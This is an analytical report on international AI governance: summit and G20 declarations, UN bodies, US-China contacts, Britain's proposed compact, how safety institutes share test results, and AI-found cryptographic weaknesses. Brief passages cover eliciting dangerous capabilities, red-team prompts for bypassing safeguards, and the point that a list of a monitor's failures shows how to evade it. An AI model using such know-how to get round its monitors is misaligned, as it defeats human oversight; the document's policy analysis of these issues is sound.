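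Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the safety language became vaguer, as one would expect from the overlap argument. But the number of signatories cannot be the whole explanation, because 28 countries, including the United States and China, had accepted strong language about catastrophe at Bletchley. The hosts also shifted the summits' focus from safety to "action" and then "impact", and the United States elected a new president. Over the same period, the language on access became more favorable, partly because frontier states give up so little by agreeing to it. A government that wants to sell its country's AI abroad sacrifices nothing by endorsing the spread of AI.

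### Three G20 texts

The G20 is useful for tracking changes in wording because its membership stays nearly constant while its host changes every year. Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. Turobov also notes that the G20's cooperative approach left broader economic power structures largely unexamined.

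Brazil's G20 presidency came closest to examining the two goals. The G20's digital economy ministers (2024), who met in Maceió in September 2024, put AI under the heading of "inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction". They noted "with concern" that AI might widen digital divides "within and between countries", which covers both meanings of equitable distribution. They wanted "equitable access to and sharing of its benefits" and listed ways to achieve this, including capacity building, joint research, open-source technology and voluntary technology transfer.

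South Africa's G20 presidency moved the emphasis from dividing the benefits of AI to taking part in decisions about it. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), issued in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, records a need for "meaningful participation of all nations" in shaping AI. It is also more specific about Africa, promising to promote access to computing power in African countries and acknowledging an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform that the African Union developed with South Africa. However, this more ambitious wording had weaker backing than Brazil's declaration, because it came from the chair, whereas the ministers issued Brazil's declaration jointly.

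The United States hosted the ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. They adopted a general statement, a set of AI Prosperity Objectives, and the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. The principles apply to every emerging technology and do not name AI, so it would be unfair to infer much from their omission of AI's risks. But the general statement discusses AI at length, and the table groups the Chapel Hill texts together.

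| | Maceió, 2024 | Cape Town, 2025 | Chapel Hill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Ministers' joint declaration | Chair's statement | Ministers' joint statement, principles and objectives |
| Main aim | Inclusive development, less inequality | Participation of all nations | Growth, innovation and adoption |
| Gap between countries | AI may widen it | Compute, data and training for Africa | Not mentioned as a problem |
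| Technology transfer | Promoted, if voluntary | Open software and data, on voluntary terms | Voluntary partnerships; compulsory transfer is a trade barrier |
| UN resolutions on AI | Names both from 2024 | Names both from 2024 | Names neither |
| National control | Respect for each country's laws | Each jurisdiction "entitled" to regulate | "Preserve national sovereignty" |

In each of the three years, officials referred to the G20's 2019 AI Principles, preferred "human-centric" and risk-based approaches, and supported capacity building. Capacity building is the last of Chapel Hill's nine principles on adopting technology.

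By 2026, references to inequality, the UN resolutions and open-source technology had disappeared, and "fundamental freedoms" had replaced "human rights". The Chapel Hill ministers named developing countries as recipients of help only once, in a passage on running intellectual property systems. They still wrote that "the benefits of innovation are widely shared", but in a sentence about preparing workers. The G20 (2026) objectives also tie wide sharing to "access to AI skills development for all our peoples". Workers in different countries could benefit from that access through their own national programmes, but it does not move resources between countries.

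Several ideas were new. Ministers agreed to weigh the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they regulate, to rely on existing regulators where they can, and to let consumers choose the AI models that suit them "through free market competition". They also wanted to "strengthen national competitiveness". This wording is closer to the language of rivalry than anything Turobov found, though it still falls short of describing a race.

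Sovereignty had already appeared in the Cape Town statement, which also affirms each jurisdiction's right to regulate and encourages "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". In that phrase, "sovereign" refers to having the means to build AI, while at Chapel Hill sovereignty means keeping the rules national. Both are part of technological self-determination, but a country without chips gains much more from having the means to build AI than from keeping its own rules.

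Washington's supporters can reasonably defend the new text by arguing that slow regulation is also unjust when it makes a poor patient wait years for an AI diagnosis, and that growth has lifted more people out of poverty than summit declarations have. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that countries as different as China, Russia and the European members accepted the principles, and that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the result "a historic moment of unity". But under consensus, a government's acceptance shows only that it could tolerate the text, and perhaps that it wanted to avoid a quarrel with the host.

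It is also unclear whether every G20 member attended the Chapel Hill meeting. TechRepublic reports that all members backed the principles, but the ministers describe themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. If South Africa was also absent from Chapel Hill, the government that led the 2025 text had no part in replacing it.

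The G20 ministers' texts were milder than what the United States had sought. The day before they appeared, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official as saying that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The ministers wrote that they would use existing rules "where appropriate", limit new regulation to gaps, and allow "for engagement in international discussions". A government can still set up a new regulator under that wording.

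### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN General Assembly is the natural place to raise the distribution of AI benefits because most of its 193 members are developing countries and it can vote when consensus fails. In March 2024 it adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and in July 2024 a Chinese-led one on international cooperation in capacity building. Each government supported the other's text, and both passed by consensus, as the ministers at Maceió noted. The American draft started from safety and the Chinese one from capacity building, but both promised to help developing countries. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

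In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a state or distribute funds, but a scientist from a small country can influence what the panel reports, and every government can speak in the Dialogue. Giving countries this say in governance costs less than giving them chips, and may matter less.

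The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. A single objection might have blocked the text in the G20, but it did not stop the appointments in the Assembly. However, the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, has no commitment to the panel's findings.

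China has also proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and China's government suggested basing the organisation there. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi Jinping promoted the proposal again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal, without an agreed charter.

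A charter would have to settle whether members vote equally, whether they receive compute or only training, and what happens to a government that also buys American AI. Supporters can reasonably argue that existing bodies have not delivered much equipment to poor countries, and that an offer from a large supplier to do so should be considered. Sceptics can point out that a Chinese headquarters and Chinese money would give Beijing considerable influence over the agenda, much as hosting a summit does for the host government.

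Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, see two dangers in how these bodies are developing. Rival regimes, one under the G7 group of rich democracies and the other under China, could split technical standards and disrupt the supply of AI. The new UN mechanisms could also lack substance. These dangers probably reinforce each other, since governments that expect little from the UN have more reason to build or join a rival regime. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held on 23 July, describes the United States and China moving further apart that summer.

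### Washington and Beijing

The two frontier states have also talked directly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump hosted Xi in Washington for three days in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The visit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

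Trump ruled out closer cooperation with China on AI on the day Xi went home. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He also compared fears about AI to hoaxes, four days after the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had urged leaders to enact guardrails. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also rejected joint safety work, in the week he announced his voluntary accord with six American companies.

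His argument is a good one for capability. A leading country that shares models or training methods narrows its lead, and the country behind has more to gain from both sharing and a slowdown. The argument works less well for information about accidents. If a Chinese company lost control of a system, or a criminal group misused one, Americans could be among the victims, and China would give up little by warning them early. Trump did accept the incident channel. The joint work he rejected falls between these two cases because some safety research also helps people build stronger models. The two sides would have to go through it topic by topic.

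Xi and Trump met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presents these as contrasting approaches to governance. Xi's wording was close to what Andy Burnham would ask for eleven days later. China could still be a difficult partner for Britain, because a government that supports human control in principle may refuse to allow inspections of its laboratories.

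The agreements reported from Washington cover accidents, military crises and trade, but not poorer countries' access to AI. Two governments that dominate a technology can make each other safer without involving other countries, and may find it easier to leave them out.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four guardrails:

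- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and out of reach of "bad actors".

None of these guardrails addresses distribution between countries. The guardrail on public confidence comes closest because it concerns benefits, but it could be satisfied even if only rich countries' hospitals had AI. The guardrail on disclosure might spread knowledge if "governments" means all governments, not just those that host developers. Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries is a real transfer, but it would help them assess AI rather than obtain it.

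There is a case for leaving distribution out of the compact. The danger Burnham describes could be close, and governments are more likely to agree on a short text about control than on one that must also settle who pays for data centres in Africa. Trump's government would probably resist a redistributive clause even more than a safety one. But Brazil, South Africa and the African Union have all endorsed texts that ask for access, and the compact offers them protection but not access. They might accept that, since an uncontrolled system would threaten them too, or they might decide that their consent is all they have to trade and ask for compute or training in return.

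Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. The distribution of compute supports this, since a compact without them would leave out most of the systems it is meant to control. Each country would also have a reason to refuse a compact that excluded the other, because neither will readily accept a limit that its rival escapes.

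Britain has little to bargain with in Washington or Beijing. It lacks the US government's direct influence over the leading companies, the EU's power to shape a market and China's economic weight. Its push for global AI rules may also conflict with its AI defence partnership with the United States. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Burnham's first UN speech in September covered both. The partnership could make the US government more willing to listen to Britain, but it could also make China doubt Britain's impartiality.

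The alternative is to begin with countries that already agree. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate, and calls for Britain to help them do so. Middle powers are countries with real economic or scientific weight that do not lead in frontier AI. The Greek news site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists its obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and very little time.

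A smaller group of countries could agree on more than a larger one. Its members could adopt common tests and require any company that sells AI in their countries to pass them. If their combined market were large enough, American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to comply, whatever their governments had signed. But market rules apply only to products. A system that improves itself does so inside the developer's data centre, perhaps long before anybody offers it for sale, and the group cannot control what happens there.

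The better strategy therefore depends on the goal. For loss of control, Krasodomski's argument seems to me hard to refute. For access, a coalition could do a good deal without either frontier state signing on, by pooling its members' public compute, building models in neglected languages or training regulators, though it would still buy most of its chips from American designers.

Both strategies assume that governments will act before a crisis. In a paper published in March, researchers at Chatham House (2026) doubted this, arguing that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis such as a financial failure, a misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. International nuclear safety norms followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and the Financial Stability Board and new banking rules followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. A fair test of the argument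 would also count the crises that produced no new norms or institutions. If the researchers are right, though, a draft compact would be useful even if nobody signs it in 2027, because governments in an emergency tend to use whatever text is ready.

The British government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers can argue that a national law would do little about American models. But other governments may ask why they should accept the independent checks on developers that Britain is requesting when Britain has not yet put them into a dedicated law.

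The next test is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami, which Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists for 14 and 15 December 2026. As of 5 December the leaders had not met, so there was no declaration to assess. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the summit, for discussion. The summit may have little time for them. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in July that the hosts had cut much of the substance from the agenda.

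Officials were still negotiating in the first week of December. The Russian ambassador, Berdyev, said delegations disagreed over several sections of the draft declaration (RIA Novosti, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). If the leaders endorse the Carolina Principles as they stand, Burnham will inherit a text that calls for each member to keep control of its own rules, and he will have to persuade the same governments that independent checks on developers are compatible with those principles.

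## How safety institutes share information and test models together

The independent checks that Andy Burnham wants from the G20 require someone to obtain a model, test it competently and share the results with other governments. Governments created AI safety institutes for this work. Britain and the United States founded theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have since founded or announced their own. The EU's AI Office has a similar role.

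### Getting access and running the test

Most institutes have no legal power to demand access to a model, so companies can refuse their requests. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given testers access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can request documents about general-purpose models on the European market, run its own evaluations and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover. Institutes that rely on voluntary access must be careful about sharing what they learn, because a company whose secrets are passed on may refuse the next request.

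Once testers have a model, they try to find the most it can do, since a criminal would do the same. This process, called elicitation, can produce methods that increase a dangerous ability as well as measure it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a well-known example, the instruction to "think step by step". It raised models' scores on many tasks, and some developers then built it into their products.

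The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. The American testers gave it 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45 per cent of them, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. An attacker could do little harm with these scores but more with the prompts and tools used to produce them, so an institute has to classify the parts of a test separately.

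### Three tiers of information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a method for that classification. An institute first considers whether sharing would build trust, increase partners' capacity or help institutes agree. If so, it checks whether the information contains company secrets and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or catch up with the country that shared it. If neither risk applies, the institute shares the information with its partners by default. If either clearly applies, it withholds the information from the group, though it may still share it with one close ally. It decides uncertain cases individually.

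Thurnherr calls the lowest tier "No Brainers". It includes the definition of an AI incident, including how much damage an event must do to count as one. Institutes need a common definition to pool incident reports, and the definition contains no secrets. The tier also includes testing standards, lessons on running an institute, and general testing software such as Britain's Inspect.

Detailed evaluation methods are in the middle tier, the "Gray Area". A partner that has them can repeat a test and find mistakes in it, but a thief could use them to elicit the same dangerous ability. Forecasts pose a similar but smaller problem, because a criminal who reads a prediction that the next model will be good at some crime learns which model to steal.

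The "High Trust" tier includes test results for unreleased models, access to those models, their weights, and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies. The commercial and national dangers overlap here, because competitors could learn from a leaked result what a company is about to sell, and a rival state could learn which research is succeeding. American agencies already worry about the national danger. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports their warning that Chinese companies collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them, a technique called distillation.

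A test result can move from the top tier to the middle one when the model is released, because competitors can then examine the product for themselves. Some of the secrecy is therefore temporary, and an institute could promise its partners a date for sharing the result.

The risk of a leak depends on the number of partners as well as their reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient of a document has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With nine recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. Two institutes might therefore share freely with each other but hesitate to share within a group of ten.

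Thurnherr's scheme has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Its categories are broad, so a result about biased hiring software could fall in the same tier as one about biological weapons. If every institute adopted the same methods, they might all miss the same fault. The scheme also measures what the United States and Britain would gain from sharing information. Benefits to Kenya or Japan count when they produce trust, capacity or agreement that the United States and Britain can use. That is a reasonable test for a national agency, but it doesn't measure whether benefits are distributed fairly.

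The last step is to agree on what a partner may do with the material. Cybersecurity agencies do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, in which a red label limits a document to named recipients and a clear label permits publication. The members of the institutes' network made a looser promise at their first meeting, to share research findings, results of domestic tests and technical tools "as appropriate".

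### The network and its changing names

The network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their resources were very unequal. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while the American institute began with $10 million. Singapore's institute had about S$10 million a year, and Japan's had about 23 staff. Kenya had not announced any details of an institute when it joined.

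The British and American institutes and the network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

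The American institute's purpose changed too. The Department of Commerce said CAISI would represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The EU's AI Office, which enforces regulation of this kind, belongs to the same network. Measurement is probably the area where the two can still work together, since governments can agree on how to obtain a score even if they disagree about what it should lead to.

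China is not a member, so the network includes only one of the two countries at the frontier of AI development. India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, was not a founding member, and neither was any South American country. Kenya is the only African member.

### Three joint tests

The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
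|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Open-weight and closed models working as agents |
| Languages | Several | Ten, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Several |
| Tasks | General knowledge, keeping to the facts in a given text, multilingual questions | More than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity |
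| Main finding | Small differences in method can change a score | Safeguards and automatic judges both vary with language | Methods for testing agents are immature |

The testers' most useful finding from the first exercise, a pilot, was that minor choices of method, and the techniques engineers use to make a model run more efficiently, could affect the scores. Bucknall and colleagues note that the pilot also used testing software from two institutes, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. If two governments set a legal threshold at the same score but measure it differently, one may ban a model that the other allows.

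In the second exercise, the testers had both people and another AI model judge the answers, and the two kinds of judge agreed more in some languages than in others. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers in English and 100 in Telugu. An AI judge that catches 90 of the English ones and 60 of the Telugu ones would make the model look safer in Telugu, although it behaves the same in both languages. An institute without Telugu speakers would have no way to notice the error. The testers also concluded that translations need to fit the local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions.

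The third exercise tested agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a browser. Testers can disagree about more settings when they test agents, such as the number of attempts allowed. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time, so two careful institutes could publish 10 and 65 per cent for the same agent and task. The participants said they were less interested in the scores than in how to run such tests. That was sensible, but it means the exercise reveals little about how dangerous the agents were.

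The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participants, not including the United States. All three exercises relied largely on open-weight models or public benchmarks, which belong to the lower tiers. Only two allies took part in the joint test of o1 before its release. The institutes have behaved much as Thurnherr recommends, sharing methods across the group but keeping secret material between two members.

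### What rivals could study together

American and Chinese institutes can't settle how they might work together through a network that doesn't include China. They can build on a good deal of existing contact between researchers. Chinese scientists have been American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

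The same paper asks four questions about any joint project between rivals:

- Could it advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere?
- Would it help the rival catch up?
- Could it expose secrets about other technology, such as the defences of a power grid?
- Would it give the rival an opening for sabotage?

The two areas best suited to cooperation are verification and protocols. Verification means using technical methods to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a company used to train it. This can be done without revealing anything else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which worked on the same principle, members could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents, are suitable because they mostly contain what all sides already know.

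Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations look riskier. A computing cluster built for safety research could also be used to train a harmful system, although partners who share the cluster are more likely to notice. Testing a model's hacking ability together may reveal elicitation methods or details of national defences, while testing it for false statements probably wouldn't.

The four questions work better on single projects than on whole areas. Verification, for example, includes mathematical proofs that could reveal unknown properties of a model, and it also includes inspections of data centres, where inspectors who come to count chips will also see the security arrangements. A partner might also hide a flaw in a verification tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, but this would not prevent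 inspectors from seeing a data centre's security arrangements.

The paper concedes that the questions also leave out the benefits of cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. This made a rival's arsenal more reliable but also made an accidental war less likely. A test that considers only the danger of helping a rival might have stopped the United States from sharing the designs.

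Supervision of AI agents could be a present-day equivalent. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that agents acting without oversight would rank very high among the Chinese government's concerns, and Burnham has a similar worry. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly assess the systems that monitor agents without the dangers of testing the models directly. Sharing the results would still carry some risk, because a list of the cases in which a monitor fails also shows how to evade it. The two sides could share the test designs and keep their results private.

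Secrecy protects a lead only while the rival does not already have the information and could not soon find it out, a condition that the four do not cover directly.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whom to tell that their unreleased models could find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had discovered this separately. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

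According to an Axios report relayed in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the talks began in the summer with CAISI and with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. The companies, which also included Google to a lesser extent, reportedly had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

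On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It published guidance listing older methods to find and remove from those networks, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

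Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". An AI safety institute took part in the early American talks, but the news seems to have reached Britain through an intelligence partnership much older than the network.

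Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that Germany's cybersecurity agency had made an appeal similar to the NSA's. The agency would not have needed a private briefing to do this, since the American announcement was public.

Everyone learned that a weakness exists and what to do about it, but the companies and parts of the US government know much more. Britain's agency knows at least something beyond the public statements. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

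There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret. A company can often repair faulty software within days, but replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publishing a method now would help attackers until those systems are moved. American intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work, according to the Axios report. Secrecy does little harm to defenders, because they can adopt the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail.

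The case for hiding which algorithms are affected is weaker. A hospital or a small country's central bank with few engineers has to decide which systems to replace first, and a general warning doesn't help much. The vagueness also caused other problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and cryptocurrencies plunged. Part of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards two days before the NSA's warning. However, naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and someone else might then quickly work out the attack.

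It is uncertain how long the secret can last. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third presumably could too. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The companies cite her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument against a pause, but it does not imply that researchers should publish everything they find immediately.

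Chinese researchers have some of the necessary tools. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a review of 119 proposals for new Chinese data-security standards, which the organisers had published for researchers worldwide to test. Universities in Finland and China compiled 556 findings in two months and credited Chinese models with helping to discover 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. A model from Z.AI, which signed the Seoul safety commitments as Zhipu AI, contributed to 56 of the 63. But these were experimental designs, and many of the flaws may have been far easier to find than a weakness in cryptography that experts have tried to break for decades. The review does show that openness can work between countries while a standard is still a draft and institutions such as banks don't yet rely on it.

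The NSA's two roles give outsiders another reason to want more disclosure, because an agency that reads foreign messages could exploit a weakness that other countries have not repaired. In this case it pushed for repairs, and sooner than the companies had expected, which counts in its favour. Foreign governments still have to rely on its assessment of how serious the danger is. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said companies should act in the interest of "the American people and the world", but in the same statement called the safety, security and prosperity of Americans the administration's "North Star".

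Software researchers commonly tell the maker about a flaw in private and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. This compromise might partly carry over to cryptography, although cryptography has no single maker and needs a much longer period. The American government could tell trusted cyber agencies in many countries which systems to replace first, and set a date for reviewing what remains secret.

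### Outside the network

Countries outside the network can still read the published reports on the joint tests and use Inspect, which Britain released as free software in May 2024. Members sometimes test on their behalf too. The ten languages tested included Telugu, an Indian language, although India was not among the nine participants.

Non-members lose more at the higher tiers of sharing. They do not help choose which languages and harms the joint tests cover, or write the definitions that may later become standards. They also miss the unpublished methods and early results in the middle tier. If a model is unreleased or closed, they may have nothing to test. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that even in China, a frontier state, there is private fear of an American model that the country cannot access. Membership does not guarantee a warning either,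 because top-tier information seems to be shared between close allies, so a network member such as Kenya may not receive it.

Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise would help most with the lowest tier. British staff could train foreign testers, explain how they built an institute, and help a government run Inspect on an open-weight model in its own languages. They could do all of this without permission from the US government or an AI company. The institute could not share a company's unreleased model without breaking the trust that gave it access, and Britain could not share American intelligence.

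The offer will also compete with the institute's other work for the same specialists. A country with no testers of its own would need people there for months and compute to run the tests. With both, Malawi could find out whether a popular open-weight model gives dangerous medical advice in Chichewa, which companies and foreign institutes might never check. But it would still have learned about December's cryptographic weakness from the news. The NCSC's advice to move to post-quantum cryptography is also public, but following it takes engineers and money.

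## Ways to share AI's benefits across borders

To test a model in Chichewa, a Malawian team would need trained people, chips, the model itself and money. Other countries or companies could supply any of these. Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of the AI business into three forms: sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. The table splits these forms further because some things are much easier to take back than others.

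| What moves | Who might give it | What recipients can do | How the giver can withdraw it | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Governments, development banks, companies | Train, adapt and run any model | Only by refusing repairs, software and new chips | Resale to a rival, or training of a dangerous model |
| Computing time in the cloud | Cloud companies, owners of public computers | The same, within a quota | Close the account | Smaller, because the provider can monitor use |
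| Skills and data | Universities, companies, UN agencies | Build and check systems for local needs | Cannot, though trained people may emigrate | Low, except for frontier training methods |
| Online access to a model | AI companies, perhaps with a subsidy | Use it and build products on it | Switch it off | Misuse, which the company can watch for |
| Open weights | Developers | Run, study and change the model | Cannot | Misuse that nobody can monitor |
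| Public applications, such as crop diagnosis | Donors, UN agencies, companies | Use the tool for one purpose | Stop paying for upkeep | Low |
| Money | Companies, governments, a global fund | Buy whatever they need most | Stop future payments | Indirect, through what recipients buy |

Recipients become most independent when givers can't take back what they share, but this also makes givers cautious about sharing chips and model weights. Training people is usually an exception, because it is fairly safe even though givers can't take the skills back.

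Dennis and colleagues treat danger as a drawback to weigh for each option. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, instead defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

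The two definitions classify some cases differently. If a company publishes a model that is very good at hacking, Dennis and colleagues would count this as shared access with a serious risk attached, while the Oxford definition would presumably exclude it. A loan that helps Kenya buy American chips at full price fits Dennis and colleagues' definition because it widens access, but it may not be fair enough to fit the Oxford one.

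The Oxford definition is the better standard for a treaty or a fund, because it rules out schemes that help one group by endangering everybody. But someone has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to spread, and it will probably be the states that already have them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and Dennis and colleagues note that the resulting inequality has become more contentious over time.

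### Compute, skills and data

Recipients can use compute more flexibly than any other resource, since the same chips can train a model, adapt one or run an application. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes negative redistribution of compute, which withholds chips from some countries through measures such as export controls, from positive redistribution, which supplies chips to countries that have too few.

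The paper also raises a problem with supplying chips. Policymakers may want them to stay where governments are strong enough to prevent theft and misuse. The strongest governments are mostly in rich countries, so this apparently neutral rule would leave compute roughly where it is. A fund could avoid this by assessing each applicant separately, because some governments in poorer regions can regulate compute.

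Dennis and colleagues doubt that frontier states will buy chips for other countries while trying to accumulate and control chips themselves. They think a shared pool of computing power or subsidised cloud time is more likely. A cautious giver would prefer cloud time, because the provider can adjust it from month to month and could check whether a customer is training a large model or running a clinic's software. The recipient avoids buying expensive hardware that soon goes out of date, but a foreign company can monitor its work and close its account.

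Compute is of little use without people who can work with it. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there, so scholarships can end up subsidising employers abroad unless there are also jobs at home.

Poor countries can also supply data to rich ones. Dennis and colleagues describe public data trusts, which would license data to AI developers and collect a percentage of the revenue. Developers need data in languages that their models handle badly, and a trust could turn that data into income for the speakers. The Aya project, run by the Canadian company Cohere, instead published data in dozens of neglected languages for anyone to use, which spreads the benefit faster but earns no licence fees.

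Donors have the most reason to withhold details of how to train a frontier model, because these details could help a rival and a country without large amounts of compute could do little with them.

### India's pool and its offer to poorer countries

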